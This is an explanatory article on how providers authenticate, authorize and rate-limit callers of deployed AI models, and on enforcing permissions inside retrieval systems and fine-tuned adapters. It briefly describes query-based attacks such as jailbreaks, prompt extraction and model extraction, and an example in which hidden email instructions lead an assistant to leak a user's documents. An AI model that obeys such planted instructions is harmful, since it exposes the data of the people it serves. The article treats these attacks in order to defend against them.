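# Access control for deployed AI models: how users are authenticated and authorized, and how the controls fail

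## What access control for a deployed model is meant to do

Access control for a deployed AI model is the set of checks that determine who may send requests to the model and what each caller may do with it. A model is deployed once it runs on servers and answers requests from outside the team that built it. Inference is the process in which the trained model takes an input and computes an output. The inference endpoint is the network address that receives requests and returns outputs. Some requests come from people typing into a chat page, but many come from programs running unattended.

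For example, an insurance company that wants summaries of long claim letters might have its engineers write software that sends each letter to Claude, a family of models made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *API overview*, each request goes to a fixed address and includes a header, a labelled line sent along with the letter. The header contains the insurer's API key, a secret string that works like a password. Anthropic's servers must check two things before the model processes the letter.

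Authentication is checking whether the caller is the account it claims to be. The standard definition, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers verifying the identity of "a user, process, or device". Including processes matters here because no person at the insurer logs in when a letter goes out. Authorization is then deciding which models and functions the caller may use. RAND's *Access Controls*, a guide page from the American research institute, puts identification before both steps, when the caller says who it is. An API key combines identification and authentication, because the same string names the account and proves the claim.

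Authentication and authorization failures produce different errors. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, a key that is malformed, revoked or expired produces error 401, an authentication error. A valid key that lacks permission for the request produces error 403, a permission error. Only in the second case have the servers identified the caller, and they still refuse the request. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which also offers Claude to its customers, can likewise refuse requests from an account it has identified. AWS's *Troubleshooting Amazon Bedrock API Error Codes* explains that an account that has not submitted a form about its intended use gets an error instead of an answer.

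If the insurer's request passes, the model writes the summary. The reply includes a unique request ID and the ID of the organization that owns the key. Anthropic can use these IDs to link the summary to the customer.

### Why queries matter when the files are safe

A provider can guard the model's files perfectly and still lose a good deal through the endpoint, because many attacks consist of sending inputs and reading the outputs. NIST's security glossary calls this capability *query access*. An attacker who has it can submit queries to a trained model and collect its outputs, which is also all the insurer's program can do.

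NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes several that require only the ability to send queries to a model. A jailbreak is an input written to get around the restrictions on what a model will produce. In prompt extraction, the attacker gets the model to reveal the hidden instructions that a company has placed at the start of every conversation. NIST reports that, with certain models and sets of prompts, a small fixed list of queries recovered more than 60% of these instructions. Other queries extract text that the model memorized in training, sometimes including people's email addresses, or force the model to do so much computation that service suffers for other users.

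Model extraction comes closest to stealing the model's files. *Extract AI Model*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE, describes how an attacker queries a model repeatedly, stores the answers, and trains a second model on them until it behaves like the first. Queries can also reveal a model's internal details. NIST recounts how Carlini and colleagues used them to work out the internal width of commercial language models and a mathematically equivalent form of one layer of their parameters. Many products run on the same few models, so the damage can extend beyond the provider. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* points out that an attacker can use legitimate access to find a model's weaknesses and then exploit them in other companies' applications.

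Identifying callers lets a provider, among other things, limit how many queries each one makes. *Input threats*, guidance from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), estimates that an attacker who knows nothing about a model's workings needs thousands of queries to find inputs that fool it. If an attack takes 10,000 queries and the provider allows each caller one a minute, the attack lasts about a week, which gives the provider time to notice it. This assumes that the provider can tell callers apart. An attacker with ten accounts would finish in under 17 hours, so OWASP's advice on access control includes making extra accounts harder to open.

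Identifying callers also lets the provider trace requests to an account. Ten thousand slightly different inputs may each look innocent, and the provider can see the pattern only if it knows they came from one account. It can then ban that account. NIST lists bans among a provider's possible responses and adds that vetting or identity verification may make them more effective, presumably because a banned user could otherwise return under another name.

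Access control is most effective against attacks that need time and many queries, and least effective against a single well-chosen input. A cap of one query a minute does not stop an attack that succeeds on the first try, and OWASP notes that attackers can often use ready-made inputs already known to work. They can also practise on a similar model elsewhere, then use the finished attack on the target without having sent it any practice queries. NIST warns that a motivated attacker with money can get round query limits and the detection of suspicious queries.

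Access control also lets a developer give different users different capabilities. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) starts from capabilities that can be used for good or harm, such as knowledge of virology or skill in cybersecurity. A developer that cannot distinguish between users has to give such a capability to everybody or to nobody. With authorization, it could give a hospital laboratory functions that it withholds from unknown users.

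### Stored weights and harmful content

Access control is easy to confuse with two related controls. The first protects the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. OWASP states that model access control concerns who can query the model and does not protect a stored copy of it. If the files containing the weights leak, whoever holds them can run the model on their own machines, where the provider can neither check nor log requests. MITRE's *Full AI Model Access* notes that such offline work is hard to detect.

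Access control therefore depends on keeping the weights secure and, just as much, on the developer's decision not to publish them. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) says that central deployment lets developers track use, enforce their policies and cut people off, but argues that these controls fail once models become widely available, because an open release removes every restriction that depended on the server. The paper adds that closed models can also leak, or other groups can build their equivalent. This is a fair objection to relying on access control to keep a capability out of circulation permanently. It is weaker for a model that nobody outside the company can yet match, and it barely applies to the more modest goals of limiting and tracing the callers a provider does have.

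The two controls overlap in at least one case. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through the interface, which means training it further on their own examples. NIST counts this as a form of control over the model itself, because attackers have used fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals. A caller with permission to fine-tune can alter a version of the model without seeing the weights, so it matters a good deal whom the provider authorizes.

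Access control also differs from content controls because it checks who is making a request, not what the request contains. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and providers run filters that inspect inputs and outputs and block those that break their rules. If the insurer's key has expired, the servers reject even a harmless claim letter. If an employee uses a valid key to ask for working malware, access control lets the request through, and only a refusal by the model or a filter can stop it.

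*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern models in use, lists access control, output filtering and rate limiting (caps on how much a caller may use) separately. Ansari found all three in commercial operation at AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the four providers he examined. He is much less confident about their strength against a determined attacker. He regards filtering as the main direct defence against hostile users.

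In practice, the result of one control can inform another. According to Ansari, Anthropic may respond to violations of its usage policy by slowing, suspending or ending a customer's access. It can base that decision on the content of requests only because the requests are tied to an identity.

### OWASP's definition and the risks that remain

The fullest general statement of what this control is for comes from the AI Exchange, the OWASP project that includes the guidance on input threats. The project began in 2022, and its text carries more weight than most free online advice because, according to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, it contributed 70 pages each to a draft European standard for the EU's AI Act and to an international standard on AI security. The statement is still expert opinion and includes no measurements of how often the control succeeds.

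Under OWASP's current definition, access control for a deployed model is meant to "restrict access to model inference functions to approved and identifiable users". It aims to reduce attacks through the model's inputs by limiting the number of people who can try them. OWASP also expects that tying actions to individuals or systems will make rate limits, monitoring and incident investigation more precise.

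"Approved" and "identifiable" are separate requirements, and a system can meet one while barely meeting the other. For example, a service may know a customer's legal name but have approved them only by taking their payment. OWASP also writes of letting only "trusted actors" interact with the model, which is more than access control can ensure. OWASP itself acknowledges, in its guidance on AI agents (programs in which a model takes actions by itself), that authentication confirms identity but not intent. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions from a web page still passes every check.

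It is not always obvious who should check users. If the insurer puts a chatbot on its website for policyholders, Anthropic sees only one customer, the insurer, and only the insurer can tell the policyholders apart. OWASP asks the parties to write down who is responsible whenever the company deploying the model is better placed than its provider to check users.

OWASP also accepts that some models should have no access control. A model may have to stay open without a login to serve its purpose, or the law may forbid restricting it. In other cases the physical setting already limits who can use the model, as with a medical device that works only for someone standing in front of it in the hospital. OWASP still recommends some identity tracking for public models. Where no reliable identity exists, it suggests applying rate limits to an approximate identity based on the network address or device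 characteristics.

Residual risk is the risk that remains when a control is in place and working as designed. An earlier edition of OWASP's *AI Exchange*, from 2025, lists four sources of this risk for access control. Attackers may authenticate as an authorized user, qualify as one themselves, or bypass the control through a vulnerability. It may also be easy to become an authorized user, as when the model is open to the public.

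The insurer's case illustrates four ways an attacker could get access to a model. A thief finds the insurer's key and sends requests that Anthropic bills to the insurer. A fraudster invents a respectable firm, applies for a restricted model and gets approval. A fault in the server software lets a request reach the model without a valid key. Or the attacker opens an ordinary customer account, without stealing a key or lying.

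Under the current edition's rearranged list, defenders estimate the chance that an attacker already belongs to an authorized group, that someone has compromised a legitimate user through phishing or coercion, and that a bypass exists, as well as how exposed a system is if it has to stay open. This list covers insiders better than the older sentence, which hardly mentions them, but is weaker on outsiders who set out to pass the vetting. Those outsiders matter more as providers reserve their most capable models for approved customers. Neither edition gives the likelihood of any of the four. The later sections test them in turn, starting with stolen credentials, then flaws, open sign-up and vetting.

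Only the bypass involves a check that doesn't work as designed. The stolen key, the fraudster's approval and the new customer's account are all genuine. In OWASP's terms, the people using them are either authorized users or indistinguishable from authorized users, and the servers work as designed when they let them in.

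## How a request is identified, checked and limited

Sending the insurer's claim letter to Claude involves seven steps. The insurer's program presents a credential. Anthropic's servers validate it, look up the account it belongs to, decide whether that account may use the requested model, check the account's quota, forward the letter to the model and log the event. A real system may merge or reorder some of these steps, but each can fail in a different way.

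### The path of one request

According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, an API key is a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it, and the insurer has to keep its key where strangers cannot read it. Every visitor to a web page can read the code that runs in it, so Anthropic tells customers to call the model from their own servers. A program can also present the wrong credential. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* explains that the company's software libraries use a static key rather than a newer, short-lived token when both are stored in a server's settings. A customer that switches to short-lived tokens but leaves the old key in place will keep using the old key, perhaps without noticing.

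Validation confirms that the credential is genuine and still active. For an API key, the servers check the string against their records. A signed token needs more checks. OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* requires the token to name its issuer, subject and intended recipient, give its times of issue and expiry, and have a signature from a key that the customer has told OpenAI to trust. If OpenAI skipped the recipient check, someone could use a token meant for an unrelated service to reach the model. Even complete validation cannot show whether a key was sent by its owner or by someone who stole it.

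The servers then look up the account. Anthropic's *Workspaces* explains that every request runs in exactly one workspace, a subdivision of a customer's organization with its own members, keys and limits. Some keys work in a single workspace, while others require the program to name one in each request. If the program names a workspace that its key may not use, Anthropic returns the same "not found" error as for a nonexistent workspace, so a caller cannot discover workspaces by guessing.

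Anthropic's older workspace keys belong to no one and keep working after their creator leaves the company, while its newer personal keys stop working when the person loses access. For unattended programs, Anthropic recommends a service account, a named identity that belongs to a program and has no password or console login. The account's keys keep working when the employee who created them leaves, but an administrator can still see which program they belong to.

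After identifying the caller, the server checks whether that caller may use the requested model and function. When a key is used within a project, OpenAI requires both the key and its user's role in the project to include the relevant permission. The key's permissions and the user's role can each be too broad or out of date. A new key has full permissions by default, according to OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions*, and a change to a user's role can take up to 30 minutes to spread through the system.

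If a caller has permission but has used up its quota, the provider returns error 429. Several programs often share one quota, so a fault in one, such as an endless loop, can block the rest.

If the request passes, the system forwards it to the model, often through a gateway. A gateway is software in front of one or more models that checks credentials, applies limits and forwards requests. The worst failure at this step is a second route to the model that bypasses the gateway and all its checks. A request can also fail because the model is overloaded. OpenAI uses error 503 for this, so that customers can tell it apart from an exhausted quota.

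The last step is logging. OWASP advises recording both successful and failed attempts to gain access, with the time, the caller, the model version, the input and the output, as far as privacy law allows. Because a model can give different answers to the same input, the output alone proves little, so OWASP recommends a signed record that ties it to the input and the model version. RAND's *Operate*, a list of security controls for AI systems in use, also recommends logs that reveal tampering. If ten employees share one key, even a complete log can't show which of them made a request.

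Requests rejected for a bad key are harder to trace than successful ones. Anthropic's servers normally include the workspace ID in their replies, but they leave it out of these rejections because they have not yet connected the request to a workspace. Investigators then have to rely on weaker clues, such as the network address.

### What the different credentials prove

An API key is one of several types of credentials in use, and these credentials differ a good deal in what they prove and how easily a customer can cancel them.

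| Credential | What it proves | How long it lasts | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser session | Someone logged in from this browser earlier | Until logout or a time limit set by the provider | End the session on the server |
| Static API key | The caller holds the secret string | From hours to indefinitely | Disable or delete the key |
| Short-lived OAuth token | A trusted identity provider recently vouched for the program | From a minute to a day | Block new tokens and let the old one expire |
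| Cloud identity role | The cloud platform has given the program this role | The role lasts until someone changes it; its temporary credentials expire sooner | Remove the role or its permissions |
| Mutual TLS certificate | The machine holds the private key for an accepted certificate | Until the certificate's expiry date | Stop trusting the certificate or its issuer |

A browser session begins when a person logs in to a chat page. The server gives the browser a random string, which the browser sends with every later request so that the person does not have to log in again. The string shows that someone logged in, but not who is using the browser now. Short time limits reduce the risk that someone else is using the session, but they annoy users, who have to log in more often.

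Static API keys are the simplest credential for programs. Anthropic lets the creator of a key choose a lifetime from three hours to 30 days, a custom period, or no expiry. The lifetime can't be changed later, but a customer can disable the key temporarily or delete it permanently at any time. If nobody notices that a key has leaked, only an expiry date will stop it from working.

A program that uses short-lived tokens does not need a stored key. These tokens use OAuth, a standard for issuing credentials with limited permissions. The program first gets a signed statement of its identity from an identity provider, a service that the customer already uses to identify its staff and software. It sends this statement to the model provider, which checks the signature, compares the contents with rules the customer has set and returns a temporary token. Anthropic and OpenAI call this workload identity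 federation.

OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* gives an example with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on a company's code. The job's identity statement includes the code repository and the branch, which is the version of the code the job is running. The customer's rule requires the right issuer, the right repository and that repository's main branch. If the rule checked only the issuer and the repository, a job on any branch, even an unreviewed experimental one, could get a token. OpenAI issues a token only if exactly one active rule matches, and it advises customers to match exact values where they can.

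An Anthropic token lasts for the period set in the customer's rule (60 seconds to 24 hours) or twice the time left on the identity statement, whichever is shorter, but always at least 60 seconds. An OpenAI token lasts at most an hour and never outlasts the identity statement. If the rule allows an hour and the statement has ten minutes left, Anthropic's token lasts 20 minutes and OpenAI's lasts ten. By default, Anthropic also rejects an identity statement with a unique ID if someone has already exchanged it, so an eavesdropper cannot use a copy.

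Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) correctly says that the method leaves no static Anthropic credentials to leak. But the method is only as secure as the identity provider, according to Anthropic's documentation. If a program uses a permanent password to obtain its identity statement, someone who steals that password can keep obtaining new tokens.

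A cloud identity role works in a similar way, except that the cloud platform running the program also identifies it. An administrator at the insurer gives the program a role, and the platform supplies temporary credentials for that role. Customers of Claude Platform on AWS can turn these credentials into short-term API keys, which last 12 hours by default. The role itself does not expire, so someone has to remember to remove it.

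Mutual TLS adds a check on the machine making the request. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally only the server presents a certificate to prove its identity. With mutual TLS, the client presents one too. OpenAI's *Mutual TLS* describes the certificate as an addition to the usual key or token, and xAI's *mTLS Authentication* describes the same arrangement for enterprise customers. Someone who steals only the API key therefore cannot gain access.

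OpenAI's version does not check certificate issuers' public lists of cancelled certificates, so a customer whose private key leaks has to change its settings at OpenAI as well as have the certificate cancelled. OpenAI also checks the token and the certificate separately, so a stolen token should work from any machine with a certificate that the customer's account accepts, not only from the machine that first received the token.

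Anyone who installs a phone app can search it for a hidden key. For Apple devices, Anthropic offers a credential that proves a request comes from a genuine, unmodified copy of a registered app. The resulting token lasts an hour. It identifies the app, but the developer still has to identify the user.

### One policy, three users and two models

After authentication, the system needs a rule to decide what the user may do. RAND distinguishes three main kinds. Role-based access control grants permissions based on the user's job. Attribute-based access control grants them based on facts about the user, the resource or the circumstances. Relationship-based access control grants them based on the user's relationship to the specific resource requested.

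Suppose the insurer has two models. One summarizes letters, and the insurer fine-tuned the other on old fraud investigations to look for suspicious claims. The fraud model may have memorized confidential details, so fewer people should be able to query it. Three people try to use the models on a Tuesday evening. Amina is an engineer in the claims department. Ben was a contractor on the same team until his contract ended on Monday, but nobody has removed his account. Chloe, a fraud investigator working from home, is responsible for claim 101 but not claim 102.

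Under the role-based policy, engineers may use the summary model, and investigators may use both the summary and fraud models. Under the attribute-based policy, anyone with a current contract may use the summary model, and current fraud staff on the office network may use the fraud model. Under the relationship-based policy, anyone listed as a member of the claims project may use the summary model, which includes all three people, and the investigator responsible for a claim may use the fraud model on that claim.

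| User | Role-based | Attribute-based | Relationship-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | Summary model | Summary model | Summary model |
| Ben | Summary model | Neither model | Summary model |
| Chloe | Both models | Summary model | Summary model; fraud model for claim 101 only |

The role-based policy is the easiest to read and audit, but it lets Ben in until somebody removes his role. The attribute-based policy shuts him out as soon as his contract ends, if the personnel records are right, but it also stops Chloe from doing legitimate work at home. Only the relationship-based policy keeps her away from claim 102, and it depends on an accurate list of who is responsible for what. A sensible insurer would probably combine all three policies and require an investigator's role, a current contract and responsibility for the claim. RAND reports that OWASP prefers attributes and relationships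 to roles where they suit the system.

Model providers mostly base access on roles. Anthropic's *Claude Console roles and permissions* lists six, from a basic user who cannot view API keys to an administrator. Providers also let customers control access by some attributes, such as the network address a request comes from. They cannot apply the rule about claim 101 because they do not know which investigator is responsible for which claim, so the insurer has to enforce that rule in its own software.

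Policies can also combine in unexpected ways, because the narrowest rule does not always win. OpenAI adds a user's roles together, so giving Ben a second, narrower role does not reduce his access. OpenAI's *RBAC Settings Recommendations for Edu* (2025) states that in the ChatGPT workspaces it covers, a rule that allows something overrides a rule that denies it. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* explains that a project's list of permitted addresses replaces the organization's list, so if the organization permits only the office network and one project permits a wider range, the wider range applies to that project. Groq, a company that runs models for developers, has a stricter policy. Its *Model permissions* states that a project can narrow the organization's choice of models but cannot add one that the organization has blocked.

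### Why a valid key should not work for every model

If every valid key worked with every model, the key Ben used for summarizing letters would also give him, or anyone who stole it, access to the fraud model. Restricting each key to the models its program needs limits the damage from a leak and keeps experimental programs away from expensive models. RAND recommends giving each application its own credential, with only the privileges it needs.

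OpenAI's *Model, tool, and data controls with Terraform* shows how a customer can use Terraform, a common tool for managing settings as code, to restrict which models a project can access. The customer lists either the permitted models or the forbidden ones. A permitted list is safer because, with a forbidden list, the project can access any new model that becomes available to the organization until someone adds it to the list. A permitted list also follows the advice to deny access by default, which RAND takes from OWASP.

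The same settings control what a model can do for the caller. For instance, a project can be allowed to search files but not the web, or to use a model but not run code. OpenAI separates these permissions from its usage tiers, which depend on how much a customer has spent. Reaching a higher tier raises the customer's limits but does not grant access to every model.

Providers must also decide what to tell a caller they refuse. OpenAI's "model not found" error can mean that the name is wrong, that the model has been retired or that the project may not use it. LangDB's *Model Access Control*, which documents a commercial gateway, describes an explicit "access denied" error. The explicit error makes the problem easier for honest developers to fix, but it may confirm to an outsider that a restricted model exists.

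### Quotas

A quota limits how much a caller can do with its permissions. Providers usually set separate quotas for the number of requests, the amount of text sent and the amount returned. They measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, unrelated to the tokens used as credentials.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* says that the company uses the token bucket method. The bucket holds up to *B* requests and refills at *r* requests a minute. Each request takes one out, and the servers refuse requests while the bucket is empty. A caller can therefore make at most *B* + *rt* requests in any period of *t* minutes. With a bucket of 60 and a refill rate of 60 a minute, a caller who has been idle can send 60 requests at once and then one every second. A smaller bucket allows the same long-run rate with smaller bursts. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one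 a second, so a burst can fail even if the caller's total for the minute is within the limit.

A limit of one query a minute would make an attack of 10,000 queries take about a week, but these commercial quotas are far looser. For Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest of Anthropic's three standard tiers allows 4,000 requests and 400,000 output tokens a minute. At that rate, the same attack would take two and a half minutes if the answers were very short, or 25 minutes if each ran to 1,000 tokens. Anthropic starts some new customers on lower limits, and the lowest standard tier has a monthly spending cap of $500, which could stop a longer attack. But the per-minute limits seem better suited to sharing capacity among customers than to slowing a patient attacker.

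The effect of a limit also depends on whose requests the provider counts together. OWASP prefers a separate limit for each user, key or session. OpenAI sets its limits for organizations and projects, while the French model developer Mistral AI sets them for each workspace, according to its *Usage limits*. A customer can also divide its own share. In Anthropic's example, an organization with 40,000 input tokens a minute restricts one workspace to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others.

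None of this distinguishes between the policyholders who use the insurer's chatbot, so one of them could use up the quota for everybody. OpenAI advises its customers to set their own limits for individual users. OWASP also suggests an overall cap, since an attacker may spread requests over many accounts.

OWASP and RAND give quotas different priority. OWASP calls rate limiting a primary control against many attacks through a model's inputs. RAND includes per-source limits in its full list of controls but not in its shorter *Baseline Security Controls*, which does include separate credentials for each application and the protection of keys. RAND's order seems reasonable for a company that can implement only a few controls, because a per-caller quota does little until the system can tell callers apart.

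### Checks at the gateway, the application and the endpoint

OWASP recommends enforcing access control at the gateway, in the application and at the model's endpoint, so that one failure does not expose the model. Each layer also has information the others lack.

When a policyholder asks the insurer's chatbot about a claim, the application can identify her from her login and check that the claim is hers. The gateway may receive only the chatbot's credential, but it handles traffic from all the insurer's applications, so it can apply the same model permissions and quotas to each of them. The endpoint is the last place to stop a request that bypasses the gateway, so it should accept requests only from the gateway or from callers who can authenticate themselves.

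Omitting the check at the application, the gateway or the endpoint creates a gap. If only the application checks users, someone who finds the gateway's address can skip the application. If only the gateway checks, an intruder on the company's internal network may be able to contact the endpoint directly. If only the endpoint checks, it cannot distinguish one policyholder from another. RAND repeats OWASP's advice to check permissions on every request, rather than trusting a caller because an earlier request was allowed.

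Each extra layer needs its own settings, and the settings of different layers can become inconsistent over time. A gateway that serves many models also holds credentials for all of them, which makes it an attractive target. Several layers help most when different teams or companies run them, because the same mistake is then less likely to appear in all three.

Cloud platforms often divide the work in this way. On Claude Platform on AWS, AWS manages the customer's identities and keys. An administrator must give a user or program a specific AWS permission before it can authenticate with an API key. But AWS directs customers who want higher limits to Anthropic, which does not raise their limits automatically as it does for its direct customers. Anthropic shows every organization on this service as having a custom tier, as it does for organizations using the version of its models that it manages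 on Google Cloud.

The division makes faults harder to locate. According to Anthropic's *Errors*, an authentication error on the AWS service may come from a bad API key or a problem with the customer's AWS credentials. Anthropic sends customers with payment problems to AWS's marketplace.

It also means the same model family can have several separate sets of keys. Keys from Anthropic's own console do not work on Claude Platform on AWS, and neither do keys for Amazon Bedrock, AWS's older service for running various companies' models. A key leaked from one service therefore does not give access to the others. But if the insurer uses all three and dismisses an employee, it has to cancel that person's access on each one. The customer is responsible for cancelling access and for checking its own users, whichever company runs the model.

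### Software agents

Requests from agents are harder to identify, check and limit because no person is at the keyboard. An agent cannot type in a code sent to a phone, and it may make thousands of calls overnight. A permanent key shared by every agent would let them log in without a person, but the logs could not distinguish the agents, and cancelling the key would stop all of them. OWASP advises giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials that work only for particular services and operations. Separate infrastructure should issue, replace and cancel these credentials, because an agent that managed its own could be tricked into revealing them or could keep working after its owner tried to stop it.

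Several products now use this approach. *Authenticate Agents with their own Agent ID to Claude API*, from the identity software company WSO2, describes an agent that logs in to WSO2's server with an ID and a secret, receives a signed identity statement and exchanges it for a temporary Claude token. The agent doesn't need an Anthropic key, but its secret must still be protected. CrewAI, a platform for running teams of agents, avoids storing Google cloud credentials by giving each run a short-lived identity statement that Google exchanges for access. The same method works in the other direction. Anthropic's *Federated cloud access* explains how its Claude Tag service uses a short-lived signed token to prove its identity to a customer's systems.

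These methods identify the agent, but an organization often also needs to know which person the agent is working for. Suppose Chloe asks an agent to prepare the file on claim 101, and that agent uses a second agent to read the medical reports. If each agent presents only its own credential, the system that holds the reports receives a request that identifies the second agent but not Chloe. The second agent probably has permission to read every claim, because it works for all the investigators. Chloe could then get the reports on claim 102 by asking for them, even if she isn't allowed to read them.

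OWASP recommends passing the original person's identity along the whole chain. Every call should include a reference that the receiver can verify, identifying both the agent that delegated the task and the human who started it. The records system can then allow only what Chloe and the agents are all permitted to do, so it gives her claim 101 and refuses claim 102. The log also records who made the request.

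The usual short-lived tokens do not by themselves tie a request to the user who made it. OpenAI's API tokens represent a service account, not a user. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, an administrator can link a program to a particular ChatGPT user, but that user is chosen in advance and may not be the one who made the request. OpenAI also lets applications attach a safety identifier to their requests, which links signs of abuse to an individual user without revealing who the user is. This helps with later investigation but does not change the user's permissions. The customer has to build whatever else is needed to connect each request to a user and that user's permissions.

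OWASP says that if the first agent trusts the second, and the second trusts an outside company's agent, the first should not automatically trust the outsider. Each pair of agents has to authenticate each other, and should do so again after either agent's model or operator changes. Permissions should also end with the task. When the file on claim 101 is finished, the system should cancel the agents' credentials and issue new ones for the next job, so that an agent does not gradually collect access to everything it has worked on.

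OWASP acknowledges that all this checking slows down systems in which agents exchange many messages. Some older services are also an obstacle because they accept only static keys and cannot read a delegation chain. An insurer with such a service could put a gateway in front of it that checks the chain and holds the static key without sharing it. Every request would reach the old service under the same key, so the gateway's log would be the only useful record of who made each one.

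## Access rules enforced inside the model

Suppose an insurer trains a fraud model on files from old investigations, and one user, Chloe, is allowed to read only some of those files. A check at the endpoint can only admit or refuse her request, so it can't control which files influence the answer. If she asks how staged car accidents usually work, the answer may draw on a file she isn't allowed to open.

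The Microsoft position paper *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) warns that fine-tuning a model on documents from many departments removes the barriers between them. The model can reveal a confidential pay policy just by paraphrasing it. Tools that scan outputs for sensitive patterns, such as account numbers, cannot detect whether an answer came from a document the user isn't allowed to read.

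A company can avoid the problem by keeping restricted knowledge out of the weights and fetching it for each user. It can also put each group's knowledge in separate weights, or leave everything in one set of weights and train the model to withhold some of it.

### Filtering documents before the model reads them

In retrieval-augmented generation, an application looks up documents to help answer a question. It first cuts the documents into passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the application turns it into an embedding too, finds the passages with the closest embeddings and adds them to the prompt. The text stays in a database, so each document can have its own permissions.

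The access check can come before or after the search. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls filtering after the search the easiest method to build and the weakest, because the database has already returned the forbidden passages and only one filter keeps them from the model. A safer method stores access attributes with each passage and applies them during the search, although a policy change may then require updating many passages. Separate databases for separate groups give the strongest isolation but require duplicate documents. The book's example, which involves a claims officer much like Chloe, combines all three methods and keeps the separate database for the most restricted files.

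Late filtering also makes answers worse. If the search returns the ten closest passages and Chloe may read only two of them, she gets two, even if she may also read passages 11 to 18. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, note that a system has to fetch extra results to make up for this. A separate index for each role avoids the extra fetching, but it stores a passage shared by *m* roles *m* times.

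*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems. In one of them, when filtering came after the search, the search retrieved unauthorized passages in 86.1% of queries, though this figure doesn't measure how many answers leaked. In another, moving the access rule into the database cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a difference of about two queries, so how the database rule works is a stronger argument for it than the count.

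Some systems use a language model to decide what each role should see. *ARBITER* (2025) added such a filter to ordinary role-based rules and made the right decision 85% of the time. Its F1 score, which penalizes both wrongly included and missed cases, was 89%. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, a simple fixed filter scored 93 to 94% in the same test.

But fixed filters need accurate labels. The survey describes retrieval defences that remained vulnerable when 5 to 10% of the documents' labels were wrong. Even with correct labels, a model can combine harmless fragments into something sensitive. For example, an invoice and a diary entry that Chloe is allowed to read might together reveal who is under investigation. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore recommends a second check that removes individual names and facts before the text reaches the model.

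The system also has to consider who will receive the answer. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, Alice uses an assistant to draft a reply to Bob's email. Bob has hidden instructions in the email that make the assistant fetch documents that Alice can access but he can't, and encode their contents in the draft. Alice might read the draft, notice nothing and send it. Bhatt and colleagues propose letting the assistant use only documents that both Alice and Bob are allowed to read.

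Newer designs build the policy into the embeddings, transforming them so that a question matches only documents under the same policy. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) examines the security of this approach. Even when groups are kept apart during a search, an attacker who obtains the stored embeddings can sometimes reconstruct text from them.

The published results probably overstate how well retrieval defences work. Of the 26 papers in the survey that mainly measured access, 96% reported an improvement. But of all 118 papers, 51 allowed the attacker only one query, and only 11 let the attacker adapt later queries to earlier replies.

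### Separate weights for each permission group

A company may still want to fine-tune, because fine-tuning can teach a model a specialist field more thoroughly than a few retrieved passages can. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) train a separate adapter for each security domain, which they define as a collection of records that require the same credentials. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the main model stays frozen, so each domain's knowledge stays in its own adapter.

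During training, every batch of examples comes from one domain and updates only that domain's adapter. When a question arrives, the surrounding system authenticates the user, looks up the user's domains and switches on the matching adapter. The user never sees or edits the list of domains. Once the insurer removes Ben's domains from the list, his next question runs without their adapters, and no retraining is needed.

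Users often have access to several domains. The system can then run the adapters for those domains together and average their effects, merge their weights into one adapter, or use an adapter trained on the combined data. Training on the combined data works best but requires a separate adapter for each combination in use. Ten domains have 1,023 possible combinations, although a real company would need far fewer.

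To test the separation, an auditor sends a question as a user with access to the relevant domain, then sends it again as a user with access only to other domains. If the rule works, the first answer should be clearly better. Jayaraman and colleagues measured the gap between the two answers for Llama and Mistral models on four datasets. The table gives the gap in accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Llama when each user had access to two domains.

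| Dataset | Adapters averaged | Adapters merged | Trained on combined data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1 (news articles) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Averaged and merged adapters interfere with each other, so even the authorized user gets poor answers. A small gap here therefore does not mean that secrets leaked. With one domain per user, Jayaraman and colleagues found that the model was about as useful as after ordinary fine-tuning.

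They also tested whether an auditor could use the model's scores on pieces of text to tell which domain the active adapter had learned. On this index, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With one domain per user, the average index ranged from 0.93 to 1.00. With two, the lowest average was 0.90 for combined training and 0.69 for the other methods. A high index shows that an adapter carries its own domain's data and not another's, but it does not measure how much an attacker could extract. The construction itself is better evidence, because an adapter cannot reveal records that neither it nor the main model learned from, provided the labels and routing are correct.

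The final version of Jayaraman and colleagues' paper adds a fifth dataset, of biomedical questions. The method still works poorly beyond a handful of domains and does not support deep hierarchies with overlapping permissions. In *AC-LoRA*, Lazier and colleagues (2025) choose among the permitted adapters by similarity to the question and combine the adapters' responses, which avoids training a router. This approach matched or beat other ways of mixing adapters.

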